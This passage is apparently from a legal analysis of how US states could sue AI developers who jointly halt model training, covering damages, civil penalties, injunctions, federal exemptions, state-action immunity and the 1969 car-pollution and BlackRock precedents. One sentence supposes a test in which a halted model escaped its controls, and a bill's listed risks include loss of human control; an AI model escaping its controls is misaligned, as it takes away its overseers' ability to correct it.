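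A state might instead argue that the halt kept prices up. Companies often cut the price of an older model when a better one appears, and they have less reason to do so if their rivals have promised not to release anything better. That harm would be closer to an ordinary overcharge. The developers would answer that the next models would have cost more to run and that subscription prices might have risen without the halt.

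ChatGPT subscribers made a related claim against Microsoft, accusing it of using an exclusive contract to restrict OpenAI's supply of computing power. In *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation*, they alleged that ChatGPT's price per token (a small unit of text that a model processes) reached 100 to 200 times that of competitors during a price war in February 2025. Microsoft called the injury indirect and speculative (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). The judge later dismissed the antitrust claim (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). A state suing over a joint halt would have a more direct case, because it would be suing the companies that sold the subscriptions.

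The state could also try to recover the benefits that people missed while they waited. A better model might have saved a subscriber money on an accountant, but time saved on a hobby is much harder to count as property. People pay more for a better model because they expect such benefits, so the state couldn't simply add them to the lost value of the subscription. If the model arrives after the halt, subscribers have lost only six months of its use.

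Courts are lenient about proof of the amount once a plaintiff has proved a loss. In *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures* (1946), the Supreme Court allowed juries to make a reasonable estimate, because otherwise a company could benefit from the uncertainty its own violation had created. The judge in the Google search case likewise left the question of "how much" for later. *Consumers Call Google Search Damages 'Palpably Obvious'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that consumers suing Google over search were still arguing in June 2026 that they didn't yet have to state each person's damages.

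That leniency didn't help the Facebook users who sued Meta in 2020. Their expert, the economist Nicholas Economides, thought that in a competitive market Meta would have paid users $5 a month for their data. Courthouse News reported that the judge excluded this testimony because the record didn't support it. The judge then ruled for Meta in September 2025. *Meta Wins Summary Judgment in Facebook User Antitrust Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) quotes the judge as finding "too great an analytical gap" between the facts and the expert's opinion.

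The judge's reasoning is less discouraging for a state than the result. He objected that Economides had never explained why Meta would respond to competition by paying users instead of improving its service, according to *Maximilian Klein, et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc. (user plaintiffs)*, a summary by Analysis Group, a consultancy that worked on Meta's side. A state challenging a halt would be claiming that competition does improve products, and it could point to the developers' record of frequent releases. It would still need evidence of what the next release would have been worth.

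### Section 15d and two million subscribers

The state may struggle to turn even a good estimate of the average loss into a total for all its residents. Section 15d, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Measurement of damages* (2024), lets a state estimate total damages by sampling or other statistical methods, "without the necessity of separately proving the individual claim" of each resident. But the state can do this only after a determination that a defendant "agreed to fix prices".

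Form B, the signed agreement, doesn't set a price, but a state could cite *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980) to argue that paying the same for a worse product amounts to a price increase. Beer wholesalers in that case had agreed to stop giving shops interest-free credit. The Supreme Court treated this as price-fixing because free credit was equivalent to a discount.

The argument would probably fail, because credit terms are part of what a buyer pays, while a model's capability is part of what the buyer receives. Congress also let states sue for any Sherman Act violation but limited this method of proof to price-fixing, so it must have expected some successful suits to fall outside section 15d.

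The state would then have to prove its residents' losses in some other way. Billing records would show who subscribed and what each person paid, but not how much each person lost. A programmer who uses a model all day probably lost more than someone who uses it to plan holidays. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court let workers in a class action use a sample to estimate their unpaid time, because each worker could have relied on the same sample in an individual suit. A state could ask to use a sample too, but a sample proves less about any one subscriber the more subscribers differ.

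Suppose the state overcomes these problems. The following example uses invented figures and assumes that:

- 2 million residents pay the developers directly, for household use
- each pays $20 a month throughout the six-month halt
- the halt reduces the value of every subscription by 10 per cent from the first day

The residents pay $240 million in total. They lose 10 per cent of that, or $24 million, and trebling raises the award to $72 million. The result depends heavily on these assumptions.

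| Change to the example | Residents' loss | Award after trebling |
|---|---|---|
| None | $24 million | $72 million |
| Better models would have arrived only at the start of the fourth month | $12 million | $36 million |
| Subscriptions lose 2 per cent of their value | $4.8 million | $14.4 million |
| Only one in ten of the 2 million users pays | $2.4 million | $7.2 million |
| Subscriptions lose no value | $0 | $0 |

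The last row is plausible. If the developers showed that none of their next models would have been ready within six months, the agreement would have caused subscribers no loss during that time. Any delay after that would have to be proved separately.

The row with few paying users is based on the assumption that free users recover nothing. The judge in the Google case accepted that people can "purchase" a service with their data and attention, but the Facebook users failed to put a dollar figure on what they gave up.

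Each developer would be liable for the whole award, including losses on its rivals' subscriptions. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company that pays can't use federal antitrust law to make the other conspirators contribute. A developer with a tenth of the state's subscribers could therefore owe all $72 million.

### Civil penalties and the count of violations

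A civil penalty punishes the violation itself, so the state doesn't have to estimate what competition would have produced. If subscriptions lost no value, the state would get no damages but could still seek a penalty. The total penalty would depend mainly on how a court counted violations.

California has the widest range of possible penalties. If the court treated Form B as one violation by each developer, the maximum penalty under the Cartwright Act would be $4 million in total. Under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation, the maximum would be $5 billion if the court counted one violation for each of 2 million subscribers, or $30 billion if it counted each of their 12 million monthly payments.

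A court is unlikely to award anything near those sums. A judge can set the penalty far below the limit, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines applies to the total. At $5 per subscriber, for example, the penalty would be $10 million.

California's courts have no single method of counting violations. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation per person deceived, however many false statements that person heard. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), which concerned the marketing of surgical mesh, the trial judge counted about 275,000 deceptive communications and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. An appeals court reduced the penalty from $344 million to $302 million because the state hadn't proved what the company's representatives said in individual conversations.

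Those companies deceived people one at a time, whereas the developers in Form B made one agreement with one another. They would argue that charging a subscriber $20 was lawful. The state would reply that every payment during the halt was for a product the agreement had made worse. If the state counted subscribers as victims on that basis, the developers could ask what each one had lost, which is the question the state was supposed to avoid by seeking penalties.

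### What an injunction could forbid

Section 16 of the Clayton Act gives judges broad powers, as *California v. American Stores* (1990) shows. A supermarket company had bought one of its largest competitors in California, and the Federal Trade Commission had approved the merger on condition that the company sell some shops. California sued the next day. The Supreme Court held unanimously that section 16 allows a judge to order a company to sell what it has bought, even when a state or private party brings the suit.

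An attorney general challenging Form B wouldn't need to break up a company. The order could cancel the promise to stop and forbid the four developers from making another one like it. It could also forbid them from:

- telling one another when they plan to train or release models
- monitoring one another's compliance with the halt
- punishing a developer that resumes work, for example by cutting off its computing power

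The order would have to describe the forbidden acts clearly. A ban on "coordinating about safety" would be too vague and could stop the companies from warning one another about a dangerous flaw. A careful judge would allow such warnings and might require lawyers to attend the companies' meetings or keep records of them.

The order could also limit some joint statements. In the engineers' case, the Supreme Court upheld an order that barred the society from publishing official opinions calling competitive bidding unethical. An appeals court had already removed a requirement that the society declare bidding ethical, because it interfered too much with the society's freedom of speech. A judge could bar the developers from jointly declaring that any company that releases a stronger model is acting irresponsibly, though each chief executive could still make that argument independently.

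Courts sometimes order a company to take specific steps as well as to stop illegal conduct. In the federal government's search case against Google, the judge barred exclusive contracts and required Google to share some of its search data with competitors (JURIST, *US federal judge rules Google must ‘unwind’ exclusive contracts*). The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The *Bryant* plaintiffs asked for more, including "the divestiture or segregation" of Microsoft's generative AI business (Mealey's, *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership*, 2025).

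Google already had the data, but a judge who ordered a developer to train a model would have to decide how large the model should be, how much to spend on it and when it was good enough. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that courts are poorly suited to act as "central planners". Such an order would also go beyond the violation, because Section 1 forbids agreeing to stop training, and a developer that had never agreed would have been free not to train.

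An order to release a finished model would be easier to supervise, but it would still replace the developer's judgement about safety with the court's. If someone then used the model to attack a hospital's computers, the developer could say that it had acted under a court order. A judge would almost certainly free each developer to release its model but not require it to.

### An order before trial

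A six-month halt could end long before trial, so the state would probably ask for a preliminary injunction. In *Buist*, for example, the plaintiffs sued on 18 September, and Levine lists the first case conference for 23 December, more than three months later.

Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. A signed agreement would help the state show that it was likely to win. Irreparable harm usually means harm that money can't repair afterwards, so the difficulty of calculating damages would help the state meet that requirement.

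Safety would matter more in deciding whether to grant an injunction than in deciding whether the agreement was legal. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court lifted limits on naval exercises with sonar that could injure whales, largely because of the public interest in a trained navy. Developers could argue that the public has a similar interest in avoiding a catastrophic accident. They would need specific evidence, such as a test in which one of the halted models had escaped its controls.

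The state would cite *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), in which the Supreme Court said judges can't use their discretion over injunctions to override Congress's policy choices. Under the engineers' case, competition is one of those choices. A judge worried about both arguments might suspend the agreement but give the developers a few weeks to take their evidence to a safety regulator or to Congress.

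Section 16 also provides for a bond to cover the defendants' losses if the preliminary order turns out to have been a mistake. Those losses might be hard to identify here, since the order would only allow each developer to do what it had promised not to do.

### Halting separately the next day

An injunction against Form B wouldn't make halting illegal. Each developer could still decide by itself to keep its training paused, which would be a Form A halt. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a company's right to decide independently whom to deal with.

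But if all four developers announced that they would stay halted for exactly the time left under the cancelled agreement, the state would argue that they were still following it. It could ask the judge to hold them in contempt, which can bring heavy fines. The developers would be safer if each made a new decision from its own test results, without contacting the others, and set its own conditions for resuming. One might stop for two months and another until it had fixed a particular fault.

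If a court order voided the developers' promises to each other to halt, some of them would probably resume training. If they had halted together because none was willing to stop alone, each would face the same competitive pressure again. The state could therefore end the halt without asking a judge to order anyone to train.

A developer that continued the halt alone might also reduce the damages by arguing that it would have stopped even without the agreement, so its promise caused its subscribers no loss. The state would ask why a company so ready to stop alone had wanted its rivals to sign. The state could also argue that those subscribers would have switched to a better model if the other three developers had remained free to release one.

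## Which permissions would bind a state attorney general

Companies that want to halt AI development together would likely seek permission first. A president could praise the plan, the Justice Department could promise not to sue, Congress could pass an exemption, or a state could approve and supervise the halt. Only some of these would bind a state attorney general. Federal officials can't waive a state's claims by supporting a halt, but Congress can override state antitrust law.

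### Official encouragement and business review letters

In the 1930s, major oil companies bought surplus gasoline from small refiners to stop its price from falling. When the federal government prosecuted them, they argued that federal officials had known about the buying programmes and approved. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that it didn't matter whether officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them", because Congress had created a procedure for obtaining immunity and the companies hadn't used it. A president who invited four developers to the White House to announce a joint halt would give them no immunity either.

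A business review letter is more formal. A company describes a plan to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division before carrying it out and supplies documents. The Division usually says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In July 2020 it told six drug and biotechnology companies that it did not intend to challenge their plan to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments for Covid-19. Developers asking about Form B, the signed promise to halt, would have a harder time because the drug and biotechnology companies wanted to increase production.

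A letter from the Justice Department's Antitrust Division doesn't bind a state, which sues as a separate plaintiff, and the Division can change its mind later. The letter might still reduce what a state could collect, because willfulness affects treble damages in Texas and civil penalties in California. Developers that had shown the Department their plan in advance could use the letter as evidence of good faith.

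General guidance from the federal agencies has the same limits. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on new guidance about collaboration between businesses. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Such a safe harbour would describe the projects that the two agencies planned not to challenge. If the waiver that Amodei requested took this form, every state could still sue.

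### Federal exemptions that reach state law

An exemption passed by Congress is stronger, but whether it blocks state claims depends on its wording. Under *ARC America*, state antitrust claims normally survive unless Congress displaces them, so an exemption from the Sherman Act alone could leave developers exposed to a suit under California's Cartwright Act. Courts can also block state claims when Congress hasn't. They created professional baseball's exemption from federal antitrust law, and in *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972) the Supreme Court held that state antitrust law couldn't apply to the sport's rules on players' contracts either, because a national league needs uniform rules.

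Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defence, covers state law expressly. It gives companies a defence to cases under the antitrust laws "or any similar law of any State". To use it for a halt, the developers and the government would have to go through several steps:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness.
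2. Federal officials consult the companies and sponsor a voluntary agreement.
3. The official in charge certifies that the agreement is necessary. The US attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, also has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve its purpose.
4. The government actively supervises what the companies do under the agreement.
5. If someone sues, the companies prove that they complied with the agreement and with section 708.

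The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure during the Covid-19 pandemic to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate. No administration is known to have used it to slow an industry. A president might still be able to justify doing so, because the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and AI agents have already attacked computer systems. President Trump, who has rejected a coordinated slowdown, is unlikely to try.

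The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also covers state laws similar to the federal antitrust laws, but it protects companies much less. Courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures instead of condemning them per se. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff recovers its actual losses instead of three times that amount. This limit also applies to a state suing for its residents. In the earlier example of 2 million subscribers, it would reduce the award from $72 million to $24 million.

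A joint safety laboratory could qualify for this treatment, but Form B almost certainly couldn't. The act excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to stop them from misusing one another's secrets. Adopting the halt through a standards body wouldn't protect the developers, because the act covers the body but not the companies that take part in it.

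The Texas antitrust statute doesn't prohibit activities that are exempt from federal antitrust law, apart from some insurance activities. A federal exemption that didn't mention state law would therefore probably defeat a claim under the Texas statute, but California could still argue that its own claim survived.

### The AI exemption proposed in Congress

Members of Congress were working on an AI antitrust exemption before Amodei asked for a waiver. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The provision's wording isn't known, so it's uncertain whether it covered state law, though two related proposals suggest that it did.

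Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted one proposed AI exemption in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Latta and eight other representatives from both parties introduced a companion bill the same day, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), and it went to the Judiciary Committee. No AI exemption is known to have become law by early December.

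Latta's amendment and the Senate bill both use the definition of "antitrust laws" in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which includes state antitrust laws to the extent they are consistent with the federal ones. The Senate bill adds that laws "are consistent to the extent they do not conflict". *ARC America* held that California's rule on indirect purchasers goes further than federal law but does not conflict with it, so the exemption would probably cover a Cartwright Act claim.

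An attorney general could argue that once Congress had permitted joint halts, a state law that still forbade them would conflict with federal law, and would therefore fall outside the definition and the exemption. A judge would probably reject this argument, because the exemption would then not cover the state laws that forbid joint halts, which are the only ones it is needed for.

The Senate bill would expressly allow developers to "enter into agreements" to delay the training or release of AI if the agreements' only purpose was to reduce certain security risks. The risks include loss of human control, help with biological or cyber weapons, and dangerous self-improvement. Before the delay began, the developers would have to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They wouldn't need approval, and the bill sets no maximum length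 for a halt.

Latta's June amendment would have protected less. It covered the exchange of information or assistance for "coordinating strategies" to delay AI, and a state could have argued that the amendment let developers discuss a halt but not promise one. Federal officials could also have removed the protection by finding that the companies were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive.

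| Federal text | Would it protect Form B? | What must happen beforehand? | Does it reach state antitrust law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 708 | Yes, if the president sponsored it | Formal federal findings and approval | Yes |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Almost certainly not | Nothing for the rule of reason | Yes, for qualifying projects |
| Latta's June amendment | Possibly only the discussions | Notice to the Justice Department and the FTC | Yes, if consistent with federal law |
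| The Senate's July bill | Yes, if security was the exclusive purpose | Notice to the Justice Department | Yes, if consistent with federal law |

Even under the Senate bill, a state could sue developers. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the developers would have to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, and the state could search their internal messages for other motives. A security purpose counts as exclusive only if no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serves another purpose, so an email from a finance director welcoming six months of lower training costs could weaken the defence.

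*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the bill as explicitly prohibiting price-fixing and boycotts. But in the bill, that list limits only the part on sharing information, and doesn't mention agreements to delay. If the four developers agreed to cut off a cloud company that supplied anyone who kept training, they might defend this as another way of limiting development for security reasons, while a state would call it an ordinary boycott.

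The bill would also keep the developers' notice confidential, so a halt could begin without subscribers knowing. If a developer meanwhile sold annual plans by promising its newest and best models, a state could sue for deceptive advertising. The exemption might not block that claim, because it would fall under consumer protection law rather than antitrust law.

### For and against an exemption

Federal officials reacted badly to Amodei's request. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulations can keep new companies out of a market, and he thought the combination would protect established ones from challenge. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name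 Anthropic.

The Trump administration took a similar position (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and two Republican senators also criticised the proposed exemption (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*). The Justice Department had sounded less hostile in April, when Omeed Assefi, the acting head of its Antitrust Division, said he wanted America to be an AI giant without companies colluding (Semafor, 2026, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*).

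The Banks-Schiff bill has attracted wider support than Amodei's request, partly because its sponsors present it as a defence against Chinese espionage. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that Chinese laboratories stay close behind by copying American models' capabilities, while American companies fail to work together to stop them. Google, a defendant in *Buist*, supports the bill. So does Gail Slater, a former head of the Antitrust Division, who said the exemption was well crafted to minimise the risk of rivals misusing shared information.

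Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, made a different argument in the announcement from Senator Jim Banks's office. If companies can legally coordinate on threats, Gandhi said, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". Supporters of an exception for a halt can also point out that the Supreme Court, in the engineers' case, left such exceptions to Congress. Without an exception that covers state law, a single attorney general could ask a judge to end a halt that the rest of the country wanted.

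Opponents of an exemption argue that companies don't need one for most safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller writes that companies already have several legal routes, with varying degrees of protection and oversight.

The kind of federal guidance that the Competitive Enterprise Institute requested would suit shared testing and warnings about security flaws, which are fairly easy to defend anyway. It would do little for a halt, because it wouldn't bind the states or change how courts treat safety. The Senate bill, by contrast, would be very permissive. Section 708 requires officials to decide that a halt is necessary and then supervise it, whereas the bill would let four competitors decide this for themselves and send a letter. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act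 One Pager* (2026) stresses that companies bear the burden of proof and remain liable for bad faith. But a court would examine those points only after someone had found out about the halt and sued.

### State-action immunity

A state can protect companies from federal antitrust law without help from Congress. The Supreme Court established this rule in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a case about a California programme to support raisin prices. Growers had to hand over much of their 1940 crop to a committee, which controlled how much reached the market. The Court held that the Sherman Act restrains private business and doesn't stop a state from replacing competition with its own regulation.

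The Court added that a state can't protect companies simply by "authorizing them to violate" the Sherman Act or declaring their conduct lawful. It developed this limit into a two-part test in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). The state must clearly express a policy of replacing competition, and it must actively supervise the private companies that carry out the policy. California had required wine wholesalers to charge prices that producers chose. The policy was clear enough, but no official reviewed whether the prices were reasonable, so the Court denied immunity.

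Form C, the state-supervised halt, would require the legislature to pass a law permitting developers to agree on limits. California's 2025 law on advanced AI wouldn't be enough, because it requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't authorise agreements between them. An order from the governor would be risky, because the Supreme Court has never settled whether a governor can express state policy for this purpose.

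The supervision would have to be real. The board in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), made up mostly of practising dentists, had sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. It was officially a state agency, but the Supreme Court denied it immunity because no disinterested official supervised its decisions. The Court required a supervisor who reviews the substance of a decision, can veto or change it, and doesn't compete in the market.

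A California agency's staff would have to examine the test results, decide whether the developers' agreement to halt for six months was justified, and have the authority to shorten the halt or reject it. If the agency relied on a panel of AI experts, developers' employees could control the panel only if someone independent reviewed its decisions. Qualified supervisors might be hard to find, because many of the people who understand these systems best work for the developers.

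### If California approves and Texas sues

Suppose California does all this properly, and the Texas attorney general sues the four developers under Section 1 and the Texas antitrust statute. Texas would argue that California may regulate its own economy but can't make Texans wait for better AI.

The raisin case makes this argument difficult under Section 1. California grew almost all the country's raisins and shipped at least 90 per cent of them out of the state, so people elsewhere paid most of the higher prices. The Supreme Court upheld the programme anyway. Texas could point out that the federal government had helped finance the raisin programme, whereas the Trump administration opposes a coordinated slowdown. No court is known to have decided such a dispute between two states. Texas would probably lose, because the immunity depends on who authorised and supervised the conduct, not on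 who sues.

The claim under the Texas statute is harder to predict. *Parker* interpreted the Sherman Act, so it doesn't control what Texas may forbid. The Constitution requires states to respect one another's laws, but in *Pacific Employers Insurance v. Industrial Accident Commission* (1939) the Supreme Court held that a state needn't replace its own statute with another state's conflicting one. Texas could therefore apply its law to subscriptions sold in Texas, subject to the arguments about interstate trade.

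The developers' best defence might come from the Texas statute, which excludes activities exempt from federal antitrust law. If state-action immunity counts as such an exemption, California's approval would defeat the Texas claim as well. The attorney general would answer that *Parker* describes a limit on the Sherman Act's reach and doesn't create an exemption. A neighbouring sentence in the Texas statute also excludes conduct approved by Texas or the United States, but doesn't mention other states. The legislature could have included California's approvals there if it had wanted to honour them.

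California would have a stronger legal position if it ordered each developer to halt instead of approving an agreement. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court held that landlords who obeyed a city's rent limits hadn't agreed with one another, because the city had imposed the limits on them. Developers obeying a California order would be in the same position, and Texas would have no agreement to challenge. But California would face a constitutional problem if it tried to stop OpenAI from training a model in Abilene, Texas.

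### Asking the government together

Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would hurt other businesses. Lawyers call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Court held that railroads didn't violate the Sherman Act by running a deceptive publicity campaign to win laws against their rivals in trucking. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it applied the same protection to efforts to lobby public officials. Courts generally apply the doctrine to state antitrust claims too, since the First Amendment right to petition binds the states.

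Four developers could therefore draft a pacing law together, pay for a campaign to support it and ask Congress to apply it to all their competitors. Amodei's request for a waiver couldn't be an antitrust violation either. The *Buist* plaintiffs may still be able to use it as evidence, because the Court noted in *Pennington* that a judge can admit evidence of lobbying to show the purpose of other conduct.

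The protection for petitioning government covers harm that results from the government's decision. It doesn't cover a private halt that developers begin while they wait for that decision, even if they hope to show legislators that a halt can work. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards association's annual meeting with new members and narrowly won a vote to keep plastic conduit out of its model safety code. Many states routinely adopted the code as law, so the steel makers argued that they had been petitioning government. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was private and its members included companies with a financial interest in the result. A capability limit that AI companies adopted through an industry body would face the same objection until a legislature made it law.

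Companies can also petition by settling with a government that has sued them. In 1998 the largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states, and a wholesaler later alleged that the settlement had created a cartel. In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale v. Philip Morris* (2001), a federal appeals court found the states' supervision too weak for state-action immunity, but ruled for the companies because it considered negotiating the settlement a form of petitioning. Another appeals court was more sceptical in *Freedom Holdings v. Spitzer* (2004), a challenge to related New York laws. AI developers that agreed to a halt in a settlement with several attorneys general could cite *Bedell* even against a state that refused to sign, but some courts might reject the argument.

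## Earlier cases in which rivals were accused of holding back together

Governments have accused car makers, truck makers and investment firms of agreeing to hold back output or technology. Four of these disputes are similar enough to a joint halt in AI development to be useful comparisons. All four concern pollution or climate change, and none has produced a final ruling on whether the companies broke antitrust law. They therefore show what officials will attempt, and how far judges will let them go, more clearly than they show what the law requires.

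### The smog cases

In January 1969 the Justice Department filed suit in Los Angeles against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of agreeing, as early as 1953, not to compete in developing equipment to cut pollution from cars. The case is the nearest American precedent for a joint halt, because competitors had allegedly slowed their own research and kept a working product off the market.

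The next year, fifteen states alleged in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) that the companies had agreed to treat all pollution research as non-competitive, to limit publicity about it, and to install new equipment only on a date they chose together. According to the states, the companies agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 models to fit a crankcase device to cars sold outside California, although at least some of them had been willing to fit it to the 1962 models. The device fed unburned fuel back into the engine and cost the buyer $5 to $10, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

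The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out the plaintiffs' explanation for the delay in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution MDL No. 31* (1973). The plaintiffs said pollution controls would raise the price of a car without making customers want it more. The car makers also allegedly feared that the first company to perfect a device would win exclusive government contracts, and that a working device would lead to laws requiring everyone to use it. Supporters of a joint halt in AI development describe a similar fear of being beaten by a rival, but they want to relieve it so that companies can do more safety work, whereas the car makers allegedly wanted to do less work on pollution controls.

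Time noted that the federal government had encouraged the car makers to work together on pollution, and Chrysler complained that the lawsuit would "inevitably inhibit" such work. But the Justice Department was suing over joint delay, not the joint development that officials had encouraged. AI companies that accepted an official invitation to share safety research could end up in a similar position if their meetings led to a common timetable for releases.

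#### The consent decree of 1969

The case never reached trial. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone, and after eight months of negotiation the Justice Department agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The car makers promised to end their cooperation without admitting wrongdoing.

New York, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey objected to the consent decree, as did New York City and several local governments in California. They wanted a trial or at least an admission of liability, because plaintiffs seeking treble damages can rely on a judgment the federal government wins at trial but, under the Clayton Act, not on a consent decree. Judge Jesse Curtis of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to let them join the case, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). He called the government's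 theory "novel and unadjudicated" and said the government might lose at trial, whereas the decree gave it nearly everything it could have won. New York City appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court (1970) affirmed the decree.

Federal and state officials were on opposite sides, even though they all thought the car makers had done wrong. The same split could follow a joint halt. Federal lawyers might settle within weeks for a promise to resume competing. That would help subscribers, but a state would still have to prove its damages claim from the beginning. In the car makers' case, Curtis reduced this problem by ordering the Justice Department to keep the grand jury's evidence so that other plaintiffs could request it for good cause.

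#### The states' own case

The states, eighteen of them by 1972, asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear their case directly, as it can when a state is suing. Sixteen other states supported the request. In *Washington v. General Motors Corporation* (1972), the justices agreed that the case raised questions of national importance but sent it to a federal trial court. One reason was that remedies for air pollution depend on local conditions, so measures that suited San Francisco might fail in Phoenix. That reason wouldn't apply to a joint halt in AI development, which would keep the same models from being available anywhere. But the justices also relied on the availability of an ordinary trial court, and they would probably send an attorney general's suit against AI developers to one too.

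In 1973, the Ninth Circuit ruled that states and cities couldn't recover damages because dirty air hadn't injured any commercial interest of theirs. Farmers with smaller harvests did have a commercial injury. The states could still seek an injunction as parens patriae, on behalf of their residents.

That turned out to be worth little. In the Ninth Circuit's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976), twenty-two states and other plaintiffs wanted the car makers to fit pollution controls, free or at a reduced price, to every car they had sold without them. They also wanted repayment for owners who had already paid for the work. The judges refused both requests:

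- Repayment would compensate owners for a past loss. Section 16 of the Clayton Act covers only threatened losses, so the claim was really one for damages.
- Fitting the controls would clean the air, but it wouldn't end a violation, take away the car makers' illegal gains or restore competition. The states had conceded that the cooperation stopped in 1969 and that the companies were now "competing like crazy".

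The 1976 ruling makes the timing of a suit important. The judges accepted that a court can stop a continuing conspiracy even if the people who benefit from the order have suffered no economic harm. A state that sued during the second month of a halt could therefore cite patients waiting for a better diagnostic model. Once the halt was over, the state couldn't make the developers give hospitals free access to make up for lost time, unless it showed that this would restore competition.

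The judges assumed that only the federal government could have a company broken up, which the Supreme Court rejected in the supermarket case of 1990. But they didn't need that assumption to decide the case, so the main holding probably survives. Congress passed the 1976 statute on damages for residents about three months after the ruling, but it wouldn't have helped people with damaged lungs.

The states' federal claims therefore ended without money or a court order, and the federal decree was the only lasting result. No judge decided whether the car makers had conspired.

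#### What the decree allowed

Besides addressing delay, the original decree prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the summary of *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1981). By then the Justice Department and the companies had agreed to let the restrictions lapse, but the judge withdrew his approval because they hadn't followed the required procedure.

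The replacement, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), was narrower and lasted five years. It let the companies do otherwise lawful joint research and file joint statements with regulators, but still barred them from agreeing to delay a pollution-control device or restrain one another's decisions about when to install it. A judge writing an order against a joint halt in AI development could use nearly the same terms, letting the developers share safety findings and lobby together while each chose its own release dates.

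### Texas v. BlackRock

BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard are the three largest US managers of index funds, which hold shares in most big companies. In November 2024, Texas and a group of other Republican-led states sued them in a federal court in eastern Texas. The *Settlement Agreement* (2026) between Vanguard and the state attorneys general lists thirteen states in all. The states alleged that the three firms had agreed to use their shares in coal companies to make those companies produce less coal, in order to fight climate change.

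The states alleged that the firms' combined stakes in the major coal producers were often between 25 and 35 per cent, according to A&O Shearman's *Eastern District Of Texas Denies Motion To Dismiss Coordinated Stewardship Complaint*. They accused the firms of agreeing with one another in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They also used Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which restricts share purchases that may substantially reduce competition, to challenge how the firms had acquired and used their stakes. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update* calls it unprecedented to use Section 7 against index fund managers.

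The Justice Department and the FTC supported the states in a statement of interest, a filing that gives the federal government's views in a case between other parties (Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026)). They argued that investors who use their shares to reduce competition can't rely on the Clayton Act's exemption for passive investment. No state or federal enforcer appears to have supported the investment firms in court.

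#### The ruling of August 2025

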